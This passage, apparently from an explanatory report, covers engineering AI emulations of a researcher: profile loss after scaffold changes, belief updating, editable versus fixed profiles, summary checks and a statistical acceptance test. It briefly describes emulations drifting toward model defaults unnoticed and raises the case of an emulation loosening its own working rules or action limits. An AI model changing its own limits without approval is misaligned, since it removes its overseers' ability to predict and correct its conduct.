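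Fraile Navarro then deliberately reproduced the fault. When the scaffold sent the profile on every turn, none of 20 sessions failed. When it sent the profile only at the start and an automated check-in followed, 37 of 40 failed. For example, the agent treated Paul as a third party or didn't recognize that the user was talking to it. Restoring the profile fixed all 10 sessions in a follow-up test. Earlier conversation could also preserve the identity for a while, since none of 20 sessions failed when a conversation rich in details about Paul came before the profile disappeared.

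The failure was often invisible. Some agents went back to chatting normally after the user corrected them, but when asked who was speaking, only 1 of 18 still answered as Paul, compared with all 17 that had kept the profile. An emulated researcher could lose its profile in the same way and go on writing competent research notes as the underlying model. These experiments tested identity rather than opinions and didn't involve compaction. Still, an easy precaution is to log what the scaffold sends and confirm that the profile is in the first call after every compaction or restart.

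### Letting the person change their mind

A profile that never changes creates the opposite problem. The emulation might keep raising the objection in line 3 long after the real researcher had dropped it because of a rerun with a control that shares no training data.

Suppose the probe would pass the new control 95% of the time if it reads a real feature and 10% of the time if it doesn't. The researcher starts at 60%, so after a pass their confidence should be

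0.60 × 0.95 / (0.60 × 0.95 + 0.40 × 0.10) = 0.57 / 0.61, or about 93%

In the earlier example, a control took one day and a false result wasted ten, so another control was worth running only if confidence in the result was below 90%. The researcher would now move on, but an emulation frozen at 60% would run another control.

*Personas Are Not People* (2026) argues that no fixed profile, however detailed, can reproduce how a person differs from their group's typical response. That seems too strong for survey answers, since Park and colleagues' fixed interview transcripts predicted individuals' answers much better than demographics did. The claim is more plausible for a long research project, where the situation keeps changing.

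One alternative is to let new evidence update each belief. In *Hindsight is 20/20* (2025), the system looks for stored opinions related to each new fact, and a model classifies the fact as reinforcing, weakening, contradicting or not affecting each one. The system then adjusts its confidence in each opinion, and may also rewrite the opinion's text if the fact strongly contradicts it.

Because the underlying model makes these judgments, each update could pull the researcher towards the model's defaults. *Emergi-PersonaOS* (2026) cites a study of personality changes that models generated after life events. The changes leaned in particular directions and varied too little from person to person.

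A compromise is to keep two profiles. In *MicroVerse*, a simulation by Ng, Joshi and colleagues (2026), 25 characters compete for water. Each has an original profile that it can't edit and a current one that it can. The model rates the importance of each new memory, and a character may revise its current profile only when the total of these ratings reaches a threshold. The software also saves the current profile at fixed intervals so the researchers can track changes.

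Raising the threshold from 40 to 80 to 150 reduced the number of characters that revised themselves from five to two to one. Each setting had only one short run, so this mainly shows that a higher threshold limits revision. The content of the revisions is less reassuring, because a few characters written as ruthless added rules that protect others, which might reflect the model's training more than anything that happened to them. Showing a character both profiles may also suggest to it that it should have changed. The study can't distinguish between these explanations.

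An emulated researcher's original profile should stay fixed and dated, and each revision to the current profile should name the event that prompted it. A note such as "Objection withdrawn after the new control passed" is easy for the researcher to approve or reject. In the meantime, the emulation could revise its beliefs provisionally, but it should not relax a working rule or a limit on its own actions without the researcher's approval, because those rules and limits make its conduct predictable.

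### Summarize, check, repair

Because the important items are stored elsewhere, the running summary mainly has to cover progress. The prompt should still list what to preserve, such as degrees of certainty and numbers of runs, because vague requests for accuracy can backfire. It should also include an instruction to refer to stored entries instead of paraphrasing them. Otherwise the emulation may have both "maybe 60%" and a vaguer version of the same belief.

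The check can borrow from the prompts that Salle and colleagues wrote for their judges. In one, the judge must search the whole summary and assume a rule is missing unless it finds the rule stated explicitly. It must also ignore whether the agent seems to be following the rule, since an agent can behave well by luck. In another, the judge decides whether an agent with only the summary would still know about the rule and follow it. For a belief, the judge should compare the strength, scope, reason and attribution separately.

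Copying the missing words from the source is a better way to repair an omission than asking for a new summary, which might restore one item and lose another. If the same kind of item keeps disappearing, the prompt needs to change. *What to Keep, What to Forget* describes a method called ACON that finds tasks an agent completes with the full context but fails with the compressed one, and uses these pairs of attempts to improve the compression instructions. The same method could work here with questions that the emulation answers as the researcher would when it has the full record, but not when it has only the summary.

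### The acceptance test

An item-by-item check shows what is in the summary, but not whether the emulation still answers like the person. A tester can measure this by asking the emulation the same questions twice, once with the full record and once with the summary and stored entries, and comparing both sets of answers with the researcher's own. The researcher should answer first, and neither the summarizer nor anyone repairing the summary should see the questions. If the full record doesn't fit in the context window, the tester should use a part of it that does.

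Most questions should ask for a decision without mentioning the relevant rule. For example, "The second probe transferred in 16 of 20 runs. What should we do next?" tests whether the emulation applies the rule, while "What does the researcher think about shuffled labels?" tests only recall.

Suppose there are 100 questions. The emulation matches the researcher on 70 with the full record and on 64 with the summary:

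| | Matches with the summary | Doesn't match with the summary |
|---|---|---|
| Matches with the full record | 56 | 14 |
| Doesn't match with the full record | 8 | 22 |

The summary lost 14 matching answers and gained 8. The other 78 questions don't help tell the two versions apart. If the summary made no difference, each of the 22 changes would be equally likely to be a loss or a gain. The chance of a split at least as uneven as 14 to 8, in either direction, would then be about 0.29, so this result is weak evidence of a loss.

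It is also weak evidence that the summary is good enough. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about 3 points better to 15 points worse. With the same proportions on 400 questions, there would be 56 losses and 32 gains. The chance would then fall to about 0.01, and the interval would run from about 1 to 11 points worse. It therefore makes sense to decide beforehand how large a loss is acceptable, and to approve the summary only if the whole interval is below that limit.

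Some of the changes may come from randomness in the model's output. Running the full-record version twice shows how often its answers change for that reason alone. The researcher should also answer some questions again two weeks later, because how consistent those answers are gives a realistic ceiling for the emulation's score.

The total can still hide the loss that matters most. To find it, ask the underlying model the same questions without any information about the researcher, and separate the questions on which its answer differs from theirs. The 100 questions might divide like this:

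| Questions | Number | Full record | Summary | Lost | Gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher agrees with the model default | 60 | 52 | 54 | 3 | 5 |
| Researcher departs from the default | 40 | 18 | 10 | 11 | 3 |
| All | 100 | 70 | 64 | 14 | 8 |

The default alone would score 60, so the full record adds 10 points and the summary only 4. On the questions where the researcher departs from the default, the summary loses 11 of the full record's 18 matches and gains 3, a net loss of 8. If losses and gains were equally likely, the chance of a split at least this uneven would be about 0.06, which is stronger evidence than the full set gave, from fewer than half the questions. A random set of questions may contain few departures, so the test should include more and score them separately.

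The test should then be repeated after one, five and ten compactions, in several separate runs, because one good summary doesn't guarantee the next. In Saha's run with 138 compactions, the summaries included all ten facts in 53 of 63 consecutive cases, then omitted all ten 72 times in a row. At least one question should depend on a rule that the researcher adds after the run starts, so that the answer isn't in the original profile. If the builder makes repairs after a failed test, the next test needs new questions, or the summary may improve only on the ones the builder has already seen.
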